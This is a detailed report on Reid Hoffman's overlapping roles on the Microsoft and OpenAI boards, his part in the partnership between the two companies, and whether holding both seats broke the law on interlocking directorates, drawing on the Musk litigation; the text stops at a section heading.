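# Reid Hoffman as Microsoft director and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

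## Hoffman's positions at Microsoft, OpenAI, Greylock and Inflection

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded the professional networking site LinkedIn in 2003. He has sat on Microsoft's board since March 2017. For several of those years he also sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, while Microsoft was becoming OpenAI's largest investor. He is a partner at Greylock, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and in 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, a startup that built a rival chatbot. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018, has since sued over Hoffman's membership of both boards, among other things. Hoffman's positions and their dates are needed to judge whether he helped bring Microsoft and OpenAI together, whether the law allowed him to serve both, and where his loyalties conflicted.

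### From LinkedIn to Microsoft's board

Microsoft announced its purchase of LinkedIn in June 2016 and completed it that December. The price was $26.2 billion, according to GeekWire (2026), a Seattle technology news site. The sale ended Hoffman's role as LinkedIn's chairman, because LinkedIn no longer had a board. He then discussed his next role with Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, its co-founder Bill Gates, its chairman John W. Thompson and LinkedIn's chief executive Jeff Weiner. They settled on a seat on Microsoft's board, which he took on 14 March 2017.

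In *The Mission Continues*, Hoffman gave reasons for joining that were mostly about LinkedIn. He wanted to keep serving its mission in a hands-on way. He would keep his office next to Weiner's and spend substantial time there every week, although Greylock remained his "primary job". He went much beyond LinkedIn in only one sentence, where he wrote that he would also contribute as Microsoft deepened its presence in Silicon Valley and worked "social, AI, and other technologies" into its products. *LinkedIn Co-founder Reid Hoffman Just Joined Microsoft's Board* (Vanian, 2017) quotes a statement from Nadella praising Hoffman's "ability to identify disruptive technologies" and his strategic perspective.

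Neither man mentioned OpenAI in these remarks, although Hoffman was one of its original donors (Newsio, 2023). That omission is weak evidence either way, but the LinkedIn purchase explains the appointment well enough without OpenAI, and Vanian found the appointment "not too surprising" for that reason.

### The partnership in outline

Microsoft and OpenAI were already doing business when Hoffman joined Microsoft's board. GeekWire, drawing on more than 200 court documents, traced the relationship to 2016, when OpenAI's Sam Altman negotiated $50 million worth of computing over three years and OpenAI adopted Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as its main platform. OpenAI was then solely a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. In 2019 the nonprofit placed a "capped-profit company" beneath it, which limited what investors could earn. That July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second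 billion, in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft provided 85% of the investors' contributions, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions such as a change of structure. A further deal, for up to $2 billion, closed in March 2021 but was not made public until January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. In October 2025 the two companies completed a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion at the implied valuation of $500 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services.

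Microsoft never held a voting seat on OpenAI's board during this period, so Hoffman did not sit there as Microsoft's appointee, even though he was a Microsoft director.

### What he held, and when

Most of the dates for Microsoft and Greylock come from Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), the document the company sends shareholders before their annual vote. The Inflection shareholdings come from the 2024 proxy statement, in which Microsoft had to explain a deal with Inflection.

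| Organisation | Role | Start | End | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Director | 14 March 2017 | Due to leave on 8 December 2026 | Pay of $360,000 in fiscal 2024 and $367,500 in fiscal 2025 |
| OpenAI nonprofit | Donor | 2015 | n/a | Amount not established |
| OpenAI nonprofit | Director | Disputed: March 2017, March 2018 or later in 2018 | March 2023 | No shares: it is a charity |
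| OpenAI capped-profit company | Investor | Not established; the company opened to investors in 2018–2019 | Not established | Amount not established |
| Greylock | General partner | 2009 | 2023 | Not established |
| Greylock | Partner | 2023 | Still in post | Greylock entities held under 10% of Inflection in March 2024 |
| Inflection AI | Co-founder | 2022 | n/a | Reprogrammed Interchange, an entity tied to Hoffman, held under 10% in March 2024 |
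| Inflection AI | Director | Not established | Not established; in office at the time of Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement | As above |

Hoffman's financial interest in Microsoft is larger than his director's fee suggests. He deferred all of his fiscal 2025 pay, including the cash portion, and it converted into 849 Microsoft shares. Microsoft also requires each director to own stock worth at least three times the base retainer, currently $375,000, for a minimum of $1,125,000. Microsoft's directors oversee its AI business through two bodies, and Hoffman sits on both. The full board directly oversees the risks in AI strategy, and the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee's remit includes responsible AI, competition and antitrust.

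His financial stake in OpenAI is much less clear. GeekWire called him an early investor but gave neither a date nor a sum. A charity has no shares to sell, so an investment in the strict sense, made in the hope of a return, must have gone into the capped-profit company. That would be separate from his 2015 gift, which he could not expect to get back.

Hoffman sat on Inflection's board. In its 2024 proxy statement, Microsoft described him as a co-founder who "serves on the board of directors of Inflection". His biography in the 2025 proxy statement has no entry for Inflection, but this doesn't indicate that he had left, because the biographies list directorships of public companies and Inflection is private. Microsoft also told its investors that Hoffman might count as the beneficial owner of the Inflection shares held by Reprogrammed and Greylock. Each holding was below 10%, so together they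 were less than a fifth of the company.

### The disputed start at OpenAI

Musk alleged in his complaint that Hoffman joined OpenAI's board in March 2017. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that he served from March 2018 to March 2023. Testimony by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, is consistent with Hoffman joining later in 2018.

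None of these is a finding of fact. The judge was summarising the complaint by Musk and his fellow plaintiffs, and she decided the claim on grounds that did not depend on the starting month. Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in March 2017, so whoever drafted the complaint may have confused the two appointments, though that is a guess. March 2018 is the best working date because Musk had resigned the month before and OpenAI had reason to look for new directors. It is safe to say that Hoffman had joined OpenAI's board by the end of 2018, and the board's minutes would establish the exact date.

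The difference between these dates matters for one period. In August 2017 Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost of supplying computing for OpenAI's project to beat professional players at the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft declined. In January 2018, according to internal emails reviewed by GeekWire, senior Microsoft people were debating whether to keep OpenAI as a customer. Hoffman was a director of both organisations throughout these months if Musk's date is right, but was not yet on OpenAI's board if either of the other dates is. The dispute doesn't affect the July 2019 investment or anything after it, because every candidate date puts him on both boards by then.

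### What a director owes

Microsoft's shareholders elect the board each year, and the board oversees Nadella and the other executives who run the company. Microsoft says its directors discuss with management the "investments, partnerships, capital requirements, and risks" involved in major initiatives such as AI. American company law gives directors two main duties. The duty of care requires them to be attentive and properly informed before making decisions. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. In an ordinary business corporation, that broadly means acting for the company and the long-term benefit of its shareholders.

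A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to its purpose. According to the certificates of incorporation quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the founders organised OpenAI "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purpose" and not "for the private gain of any person". Its specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. OpenAI's charter, a published statement of principles, describes a broader duty: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The certificates are a firmer guide to what the directors owed because they created the corporation.

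The 2019 terms show how the two duties can conflict. Exclusive cloud rights were plainly good for Microsoft, but an OpenAI director had to ask whether $1 billion would advance the charitable purpose enough to justify tying the organisation to a single supplier. The deal may well have been good for both sides. But when they negotiate how much exclusivity to give and what to charge for it, one side's gain is the other's loss, so nobody can give undivided loyalty to both. A conflict of interest exists when a person's duty to one body is at odds with a duty to another, or with personal gain. Here it comes with holding both positions and does not imply misconduct.

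Microsoft's shareholders can vote a director out, but a charity's donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot, and their access to the courts can be narrow. California's self-dealing statute, for instance, covers certain transactions between a charity and a board member who has a material financial interest in them. Only the state attorney general, the charity or a member acting in its name, a director, an officer, or someone the attorney general authorises may sue under it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Musk and Shivon Zilis, another former OpenAI board member, fell outside that list.

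### Independence and recusal

A director is independent if the board finds, under stock-exchange and company rules, that the director has no material tie to the company. Each Microsoft director completes a detailed questionnaire every year, and management adds what it knows about any relationship outside the categories the guidelines permit. The Governance and Nominating Committee assesses the answers, and the full board decides. The board found Hoffman independent in 2024 and 2025.

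The independence test is narrower than the word "independent" suggests. Microsoft's board considers a director's ties to Microsoft, including ties as "a partner, shareholder, or officer" of an organisation that deals with it. The test does not list a seat on such an organisation's board, though Microsoft's board may still take one into account. A director can therefore be independent of Microsoft's management and still owe a competing duty elsewhere. Both findings of independence also came after Hoffman had left OpenAI's board, so they do not show how Microsoft's directors viewed his position while he served on both boards.

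Directors usually handle a conflict of interest over a particular decision by recusal, which means staying out of the discussion or vote. The one clear example on record is from March 2024, when Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. According to Microsoft, Hoffman took no part in any portion of the board or committee meetings that reviewed and approved it. Recusal suits a single transaction better than a continuing partnership, because the partner's affairs also come up in budgets, data-centre plans and product strategy, and a director who left the room each time would miss much of the job. A recused director also still knows what he learned at the other company's meetings.

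### The years of overlap

Hoffman was at Greylock throughout his time on the other boards. He sat on the Microsoft and OpenAI boards simultaneously for five years by the court's date, six by Musk's, and less than five by the date that fits Scott's testimony. By any of these dates, Microsoft made all three of its big cash investments, in 2019, 2021 and January 2023, while he was on both boards. The October 2025 restructuring came after that period, although Hoffman was still a Microsoft director when it closed.

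From Inflection's founding in 2022 until March 2023, Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI, a general partner at Greylock and a co-founder of Inflection. According to Fortune (2023), Inflection's assistant Pi competed with Microsoft's Copilot, and its language models competed with OpenAI's GPT series. Microsoft made its $10 billion investment in OpenAI during this period. After he left OpenAI's board, his roles at Microsoft and Inflection still overlapped, including when Microsoft agreed the March 2024 licence with Inflection and hired most of its staff.

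Hoffman told Microsoft on 2 June 2026 that he would not stand for re-election, according to a regulatory filing (Microsoft, 2026). As of 6 December 2026 he was still a director, and he will remain one until the shareholder meeting, which Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) page schedules for 8 December.

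## What Hoffman did to bring Microsoft and OpenAI together

Journalists have often described Hoffman as the link between Microsoft and OpenAI. This could mean that he introduced the people who made the deal, made OpenAI look like a safer investment by putting money into it, carried messages between the two sides, or helped decide that Microsoft should invest. There is good evidence that he put money into OpenAI, reasonable evidence that he carried messages, and almost none that he made an introduction. His part in Microsoft's decision is unknown.

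Most of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, which produced emails from the time and sworn testimony by Microsoft's executives at depositions in 2025 and at the trial in spring 2026. Hoffman has said little on the question, and press accounts of him as a go-between rely largely on anonymous sources.

### Dealings without Hoffman, 2015 to January 2018

OpenAI's launch in December 2015 surprised Nadella. "Did we get called to participate?" he asked his team in a message that GeekWire found among the court filings. OpenAI had listed Amazon's cloud business as a donor, but Microsoft was not involved. Hoffman was also a donor, but he had no position at Microsoft yet, and nobody seems to have thought of approaching OpenAI through him.

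Nadella approached Altman himself in 2016. Amazon was then supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract that came up for renewal that September. In late August Altman emailed Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, that he had negotiated the three-year Microsoft deal, and asked whether Musk minded leaving Amazon. Musk slightly preferred Microsoft. This was more than six months before Hoffman joined Microsoft's board. Microsoft was buying LinkedIn at the time, so Hoffman could have spoken to Nadella on OpenAI's behalf, but nobody mentions him doing so in the published emails.

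Musk also went directly to Nadella in June 2017 to ask about 10,000 servers for the Dota 2 project, and Altman followed up in writing that August. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, calculated that the deal would lose about $150 million over the contract, according to an email quoted by PC Gamer, and called it "a non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google. Hoffman had been a Microsoft director for five months by August, but if he lobbied for OpenAI, he did not succeed.

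By January 2018 Brett Tanzer, another Microsoft executive, had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to sponsor a bigger deal. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning as just a supplier of the chips that train AI systems. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Scott's best argument for keeping OpenAI happy was that it might otherwise go to Amazon and disparage Azure as it left.

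These emails were written at the time, which makes them better evidence than anyone's memory, but GeekWire cautioned that they are a partial set, filed to support Musk's case. Their incompleteness matters less here because Musk was suing over Hoffman's two board seats, so his lawyers had good reason to file any email they had in which Hoffman lobbied Microsoft on OpenAI's behalf. Altman and Nadella had also been dealing with each other since 2016 and did not need an introduction in 2018.

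### Scott's email and the dinner, 2018

On 7 March 2018 Scott emailed Nadella and others about OpenAI's plan for a commercial arm. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he wrote. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could build a closed, profit-making business on it. Musk's lawyers used the email to argue that Microsoft knew before it invested that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable mission.

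Scott gave a different explanation under oath in May 2026, according to GeekWire, which reported from the courtroom audio. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue the plans it was pitching. OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google, and he worried that the talks would be "a big distraction". He said the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, not Musk.

There is some reason for caution about this, because Microsoft was a defendant and it helped the company if Scott, its chief technology officer, had not been thinking about Musk. Scott also testified that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology openly. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Microsoft's chief scientist had told him that OpenAI was sharing its work. Still, Hoffman was a natural donor for Scott to think of, since Scott had worked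 at LinkedIn before Microsoft bought it.

If Scott's account is right, it counts against the idea that Hoffman was already carrying messages between Microsoft and OpenAI in early 2018. Hoffman was a Microsoft director and a friend, yet Scott didn't know whether Hoffman had heard of OpenAI's commercial plans. Hoffman may have been talking to Nadella separately, but an active go-between would probably have told Scott, who was assessing OpenAI, what its donors knew.

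Scott got his answer later that year, over dinner at the Flea Street Cafe in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. He testified that he learned there that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new capped-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. He also learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million and that Altman was leaving Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he ran, to lead OpenAI full time. In GeekWire's account of the testimony, only Scott, Altman and Mundie were at the dinner.

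The dinner probably took place in or shortly before November 2018. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that Scott told Nadella that month, after dining with Altman, that the new structure offered a way to make money from OpenAI's technology (quoted in Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). If this was the same dinner, Hoffman was still "joining" the board that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with the court's date of March 2018.

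### Hoffman's money

Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, supports the part of Scott's testimony about the investment. Two days after Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment, Kahn reported that the capped-profit company's first round had included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation belonging to Hoffman. OpenAI told him Microsoft was not part of that round. A foundation therefore held at least some of Hoffman's stake, and the returns on it, capped at 100 times the investment, would go to the foundation rather than to him.

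The money arrived at a difficult time for OpenAI. Musk, its biggest early donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018. In a private exchange in October 2022, which Heath reproduced from the unsealed evidence, Altman called the situation "pretty existential" and recalled that Hoffman "supported us in a moment where no one else would". The latter can't be literally true of the whole round, since Khosla also invested, but Hoffman may have committed first.

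It is harder to say whether his investment also made OpenAI more credible to Microsoft. It did answer the doubt in Scott's March email, at least for Hoffman, the donor Scott says he was thinking of, since Hoffman was funding the commercial plan. A Microsoft director's willingness to back the new structure may also have helped. But Scott testified that Microsoft was still far from committing itself after the dinner and had technical, financial, legal and governance checks to do. In the published testimony, no Microsoft executive says that Hoffman's investment changed their mind.

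### The decision to invest, 2019

Microsoft acted in 2019 mainly out of fear of Google. The clearest contemporary evidence is an email exchange of 12 June between Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*. Scott wrote to Nadella and Gates that morning about how the scale of ambition at OpenAI and at Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, was shaping everything from data centres to chips. He had become "very, very worried" after looking closely at how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email that evening to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained "why I want us to do this".

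In the same month, Scott and Hood sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo asking it to approve a $1 billion investment. According to GeekWire, Scott warned in the memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" results that Google had achieved with its own training infrastructure. He added in an appendix that building a comparable programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked the experience and talent. He also wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to reveal what Microsoft needed to build, an advantage Google already had.

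Hood saw another reason for the deal that, like the others, did not depend on Hoffman. She wrote to Nadella and Scott on 14 July that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud services than from any capped return on its shares.

Gates, who was still a Microsoft director in 2019, opposed the idea. Nadella testified at his deposition that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own". Nadella has since recalled Gates warning him more bluntly that he was going to "burn this billion dollars", as reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nadella also testified that he and Scott drove the decision because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

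Musk accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of charitable trust, so Nadella had an interest in presenting the investment as a hard-headed choice by management. But his account fits the emails he and Scott wrote in June 2019, more than four years before Musk first sued.

The board approved the investment, and Microsoft (2019) announced it on 22 July. Musk's lawyers say the directors initially approved $2 billion, but that Microsoft limited its first investment to $1 billion to press OpenAI to commercialise its work. Microsoft kept an option on a second $1 billion, which is probably the rest of the amount approved.

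### Did Hoffman vote?

No public source appears to show whether Hoffman took part in the Microsoft board's 2019 vote on the OpenAI deal or recused himself, though the minutes of the meeting would. GeekWire reported that the board approved the deal, but not which directors voted or who attended.

There was a strong case for Hoffman to recuse himself, because he was by then a director of both organisations and his foundation had invested in the company that Microsoft was about to finance. Douglas Chia, a corporate governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, told Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, that a director in this position normally discloses the conflict of interest, and the board usually lets him keep both positions as long as he recuses himself when the other company comes up. Meyer asked Microsoft and Hoffman for comment, and neither gave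 any.

The lack of a disclosed recusal in 2019 is weak evidence that Hoffman voted, even though Microsoft later told shareholders that he had stayed out of its decision on the 2024 Inflection licence. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that companies write their proxy statements very much to fit what the securities regulator requires.

Hoffman came closest to addressing the subject in March 2023, when he announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board. In a post quoted by NECN, he wrote that OpenAI and its board had "been very careful to monitor and avoid any conflicts to date". This is a general assurance about OpenAI's board from the person with the conflict, and it does not cover what he did on Microsoft's board.

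The same gap covers the investments of 2021 and 2023. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a cumulative $13 billion put into OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about the memo at the trial. Hoffman remained an OpenAI director until March 2023. If he received the memo, he knew, whether or not he voted, how much Microsoft expected to make from an organisation whose interests he also had a duty to protect. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft kept the memo from him.

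He was also a director of OpenAI. According to Kahn, OpenAI's board chose to seek outside capital through the new company because of the cost of competing with corporate laboratories. How Hoffman voted on that board is also unknown.

### Hoffman as go-between

The best evidence that Hoffman did more than invest comes from Altman. In the October 2022 exchange, he told OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that Hoffman had been "instrumental to getting the first MSFT [Microsoft] deal done" and had "generally been quite helpful with MSFT related stuff".

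Altman had negotiated that deal, so he was well placed to know. He was writing privately, more than a year before Musk sued, to two colleagues who had lived through the same events and would have noticed if he had made something up. But Sutskever had just said that he felt betrayed by the founding of Inflection, and Altman was defending Hoffman by listing points in his favour, so he may have overstated Hoffman's role. He also didn't explain what "instrumental" meant. Hoffman could have vouched for OpenAI to Nadella, advised Altman on how Microsoft makes decisions, or argued for the deal among Microsoft's directors. The last of these would be much more serious than the other two, but the message doesn't show which Altman meant.

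The Information described Hoffman as "an informal emissary" between the two companies at critical moments, but said there was "a limit to his influence". Its main example is from 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had almost no warning. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Minutes after the public announcement, Nadella phoned Hoffman to ask whether he could explain it. The account of this call comes from an unnamed person familiar with the exchange, so it is weaker evidence than the court documents, but it is plausible because Hoffman was a Microsoft director and had until recently sat on OpenAI's board.

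Hoffman's knowledge was evidently limited. OpenAI's directors had said only that Altman was not "consistently candid", and Nadella testified in May 2026 that he never got a more specific explanation. Hoffman had also lost his vote at OpenAI eight months before Altman's dismissal. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) speculated that he might have had the stature to stop the dismissal if he had stayed. The board shrank from nine directors to six in the months after he left, which made it easier to remove Altman because four votes were now a majority.

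The Information credited Hoffman with reassuring Microsoft during the crisis. Microsoft does not seem to have needed him as a channel to Altman, because Nadella was texting Altman directly by 7:42 the next morning. On 21 November Nadella, Scott and Smith discussed candidates for a new OpenAI board in a message thread with Altman. The court released a version with many of the names restored in May 2026, and Bishop's *‘Strong, strong no’* does not list Hoffman among them. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott suggested Jeff Weiner, formerly LinkedIn's chief executive, and Smith suggested Leslie Kilgore, who had sat on LinkedIn's board. Some names may still be missing, so the thread doesn't prove that nobody considered Hoffman. He would have been an odd choice,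 though, because he had left OpenAI's board that March over conflicts of interest.

Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet used the right. Because Hoffman, one of its own directors, was already on that board, Microsoft may have seen less need to use it, but no one has testified that this was the reason.

The New York Times revisited Hoffman's part in the relationship when he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Microsoft's board. According to AI Directory's summary of the article, he played "a behind-the-scenes connecting role" over several years and helped the two sides trust each other. The summary gives no examples of meetings he arranged or messages he passed on, so it adds little to Altman's remark. GeekWire quoted Nadella thanking him at the time for "all of your contributions to Microsoft and the board", which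 is too general to show what he did for the partnership with OpenAI.

### Would the deal have happened without him?

Microsoft had its own good reasons to invest. It was behind Google, it wanted a demanding customer for Azure, and Nadella and Scott believed in OpenAI's research strongly enough to go ahead over Gates's objections. OpenAI needed computing on a scale that only a few companies could supply. Of the obvious candidates, Google was its main research rival, and Altman had already fallen out with Amazon over contract terms in 2016. By 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI had known each other for three years and could have come back to a deal without help.

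Hoffman's role was arguably important because Microsoft and OpenAI came close to parting. In early 2018, Microsoft's executives saw little value in OpenAI, OpenAI had taken its biggest project to Google, and its largest donor was leaving. Nadella testified that Microsoft took an enormous risk by backing a laboratory that nobody else was willing to fund. Someone whom both Altman and Nadella trusted could have made a real difference then, and Altman believed that Hoffman did.

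Microsoft would probably have invested in OpenAI without Hoffman, though perhaps later or on other terms, provided that OpenAI had survived 2018. He may have mattered most by helping it get through that year. If Altman was right that OpenAI's survival was in doubt and that no one else would step in, Hoffman's money did more for the partnership than anything he said to Nadella. His part was useful but replaceable if Khosla or another investor would have provided the money instead.

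## Whether serving on both boards broke the law on interlocking directorates

Hoffman could have broken American antitrust law even if he did nothing to bring Microsoft and OpenAI together. Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids interlocking directorates, in which the same person serves as a director or officer of two competing companies. Musk sued Hoffman under it in November 2024. The judge dismissed the claim because Hoffman had left OpenAI's board long before. She did not decide whether his years on both boards were lawful, and no other court has either.

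### What Section 8 forbids

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission summarised the rule in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a brief filed in Musk's case. They quoted an appeals court's explanation that Section 8 exists "to nip in the bud incipient antitrust violations". Someone who sits on two rivals' boards hears both companies' plans for prices, products and acquisitions, and could carry secrets between them or steer both towards the same decision. Such collusion is easy for a shared director and hard to detect, so Congress banned sitting on both boards. Nobody has to prove that the director leaked anything or that customers paid more as a result.

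Recusal may satisfy a director's duty of loyalty, but it is no defence under Section 8 because the director still holds both seats. Minutes showing that Hoffman stayed out of every Microsoft vote on OpenAI would therefore not settle the Section 8 question.

Most of the elements of a violation are easy to establish. Hoffman sat on both boards from 2018 at the latest until March 2023, and both Microsoft and the OpenAI nonprofit are corporations. The ban covers anyone who holds both seats, so it doesn't matter that Microsoft had not sent him to OpenAI's board. It is harder to establish whether the two were competitors. Under the statute, they were if an agreement between them to stop competing would have broken the antitrust laws.

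### The size limits, with an example

Section 8 applies only if each company has more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly its net worth) and more than $4,855,900 in sales of products that compete with the other company's. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited these thresholds, which date from January 2024, in Musk's case. Federal officials adjust them every year, and they were somewhat lower when Hoffman served on both boards.

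Section 8 also does not apply if either company's competitive sales are below 2% of its total sales, or if each company's are below 4%.

For a company as big as Microsoft, these percentages allow a large amount of competing sales. If Microsoft's total sales were $200 billion a year, close to its actual revenue for the year to June 2022, 2% would be $4 billion. Hoffman could lawfully sit on both boards if Microsoft sold less than that in competition with OpenAI, however intensely the two companies competed for those customers. At $20 a month, the launch price of Microsoft's Copilot Pro subscription, it would take almost 17 million subscribers paying for a full year to reach $4 billion. The 4% exception would raise Microsoft's limit to $8 billion, but it wouldn't help because OpenAI would also have to be under 4%, which is very unlikely for a company that sells little except AI.

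The 2% exception is probably Hoffman's best defence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months before he left OpenAI's board, and Microsoft did not launch Copilot Pro until 2024. Microsoft is unlikely to have sold $4 billion of competing products in its last full financial year before he left, unless a court counted much of its ordinary cloud business as competing with OpenAI.

The law also gives a director who was eligible when elected 12 months to give up one of the seats if a later change makes the two companies competitors. Counting from ChatGPT's release, Hoffman would have had until November 2023, and he left OpenAI's board that March. Musk's lawyers could have answered that the companies were competing before ChatGPT, or that Hoffman had to be eligible at each of Microsoft's annual elections.

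### Can a partner also be a competitor?

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers through Azure and has built Copilot on them. No court has decided whether this makes Microsoft a competitor of OpenAI under Section 8, so the following example is only illustrative.

A bank that wants to put one of OpenAI's models into its customer-service software can buy access from OpenAI or from Microsoft. The two offers are nearly the same to the bank, and it might pay more if the sellers agreed not to undercut each other. That favours calling the two companies competitors under the test used by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal courts in California. The test, from *TRW v. FTC* (1981), begins with how far customers can actually use one product in place of the other. The court also considers whether the industry and its customers see the products as competing,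 whether companies make them in similar ways, and whether each has distinct customers.

On the other hand, when Microsoft sells to the bank, it also sells OpenAI's product. A supplier that also sells directly usually wants its resellers to do well, and courts are generally more lenient about agreements between a supplier and its resellers than between rivals. This argument is weaker for ChatGPT and Copilot, because someone who pays for one assistant has less reason to pay for the other. But the rival assistants arrived late in Hoffman's time on both boards. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine only in February 2023, a month before he left OpenAI.

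### Musk's claim against Hoffman and Templeton

Musk's original federal complaint, filed in August 2024, did not mention Section 8. His lawyers added the claim on 14 November in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024), which named Hoffman and Deannah Templeton as defendants. Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who advises Kevin Scott, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late November 2023 until July 2024. The case against Hoffman was simpler because he had been a voting director of both organisations. For the claim to cover Templeton, the lawyers had to argue that an observer counts as a director and that she was there as Microsoft's agent.

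Two weeks later Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, asked the court for an order before trial that would ban further interlocks, stop Microsoft and OpenAI from using any sensitive information they had gained through Hoffman and Templeton, and halt anything the companies had coordinated during the overlaps. The complaint had also alleged an interlock through Hoffman's partnership at Greylock, but the lawyers did not press this in the motion because they considered the law on partnerships "complex and evolving". They also changed the start of Hoffman's OpenAI service from March 2017 to March 2018, which is probably where the judge got her date.

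Most of the lawyers' evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI competed came too late to count against Hoffman. Microsoft first listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report for the year to June 2024. The lawyers also pointed out that Copilot Pro offered almost identical benefits to OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus for the same $20 a month, but it too appeared after Hoffman had left. Both facts are more useful against Templeton, who was an observer during that financial year. The lawyers further weakened their case by describing Microsoft and OpenAI elsewhere in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* as "alter egos of one another" that had in effect merged. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories, but companies that have in effect merged cannot be each other's competitors.

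Musk's complaint also included a figure that could have defeated the claim. The OpenAI nonprofit, whose board Hoffman sat on, had revenue of $44,485 in 2022, less than a hundredth of the competitive-sales threshold. Its subsidiaries made the commercial sales, so Musk needed the court to treat the whole group as one business. The court might well have agreed, since the nonprofit controlled the subsidiaries, but the judge never had to decide.

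Musk's lawyers had a stronger argument about access to information. They wrote that OpenAI's bylaws entitled its directors to see all of its internal materials. In the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, they also cited interviews in which Hoffman described switching "hats" between his roles. By their account, he said in one interview that he should not be in the room when two companies he served were negotiating, and in another that he sometimes was. These are summaries by opposing lawyers, who tied neither remark to a particular Microsoft or OpenAI meeting. If the summaries are accurate, Hoffman did not always follow his own rule about recusal.

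OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was no live dispute, because "neither Hoffman nor Templeton is currently affiliated with OpenAI's board".

### The agencies' statement of interest

On 10 January 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission urged the court not to accept that reply as it stood. They wrote that resignation alone does not end a Section 8 claim, because a director who has resigned may return. They relied on *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), in which the Supreme Court held that a director's resignation had not made the case moot, so there was still a dispute to decide. The precedent only partly helped Musk, because the Supreme Court also upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction. In *TRW*, the Ninth Circuit held that the case was not moot even though the director had resigned, decided not to stand for re-election and sworn to avoid unlawful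 directorships.

The agencies added that the harm could outlast the interlock, because a company that learned a rival's secrets through a shared director would keep its advantage for as long as the information stayed sensitive. They also wrote that an observer may count as a director, for instance if a company uses one to attend meetings that Section 8 would otherwise bar it from. The point about observers strengthened the case against Templeton but did not affect Hoffman.

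They also suggested another legal basis for Musk's challenge. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair methods of competition, which can include interlocks that fall outside the wording of Section 8, and California courts look to that Act when they interpret the state's Unfair Competition Law.

The agencies took no position on the facts, so their brief is not evidence that they thought Hoffman had broken the law. They had reasons to care about the ruling beyond his case. In the previous few years, the Justice Department and the FTC had undone or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies. If resignation always ended a case, a director could avoid any ruling by stepping down as soon as investigators made contact.

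### Why the judge dismissed the Section 8 claim

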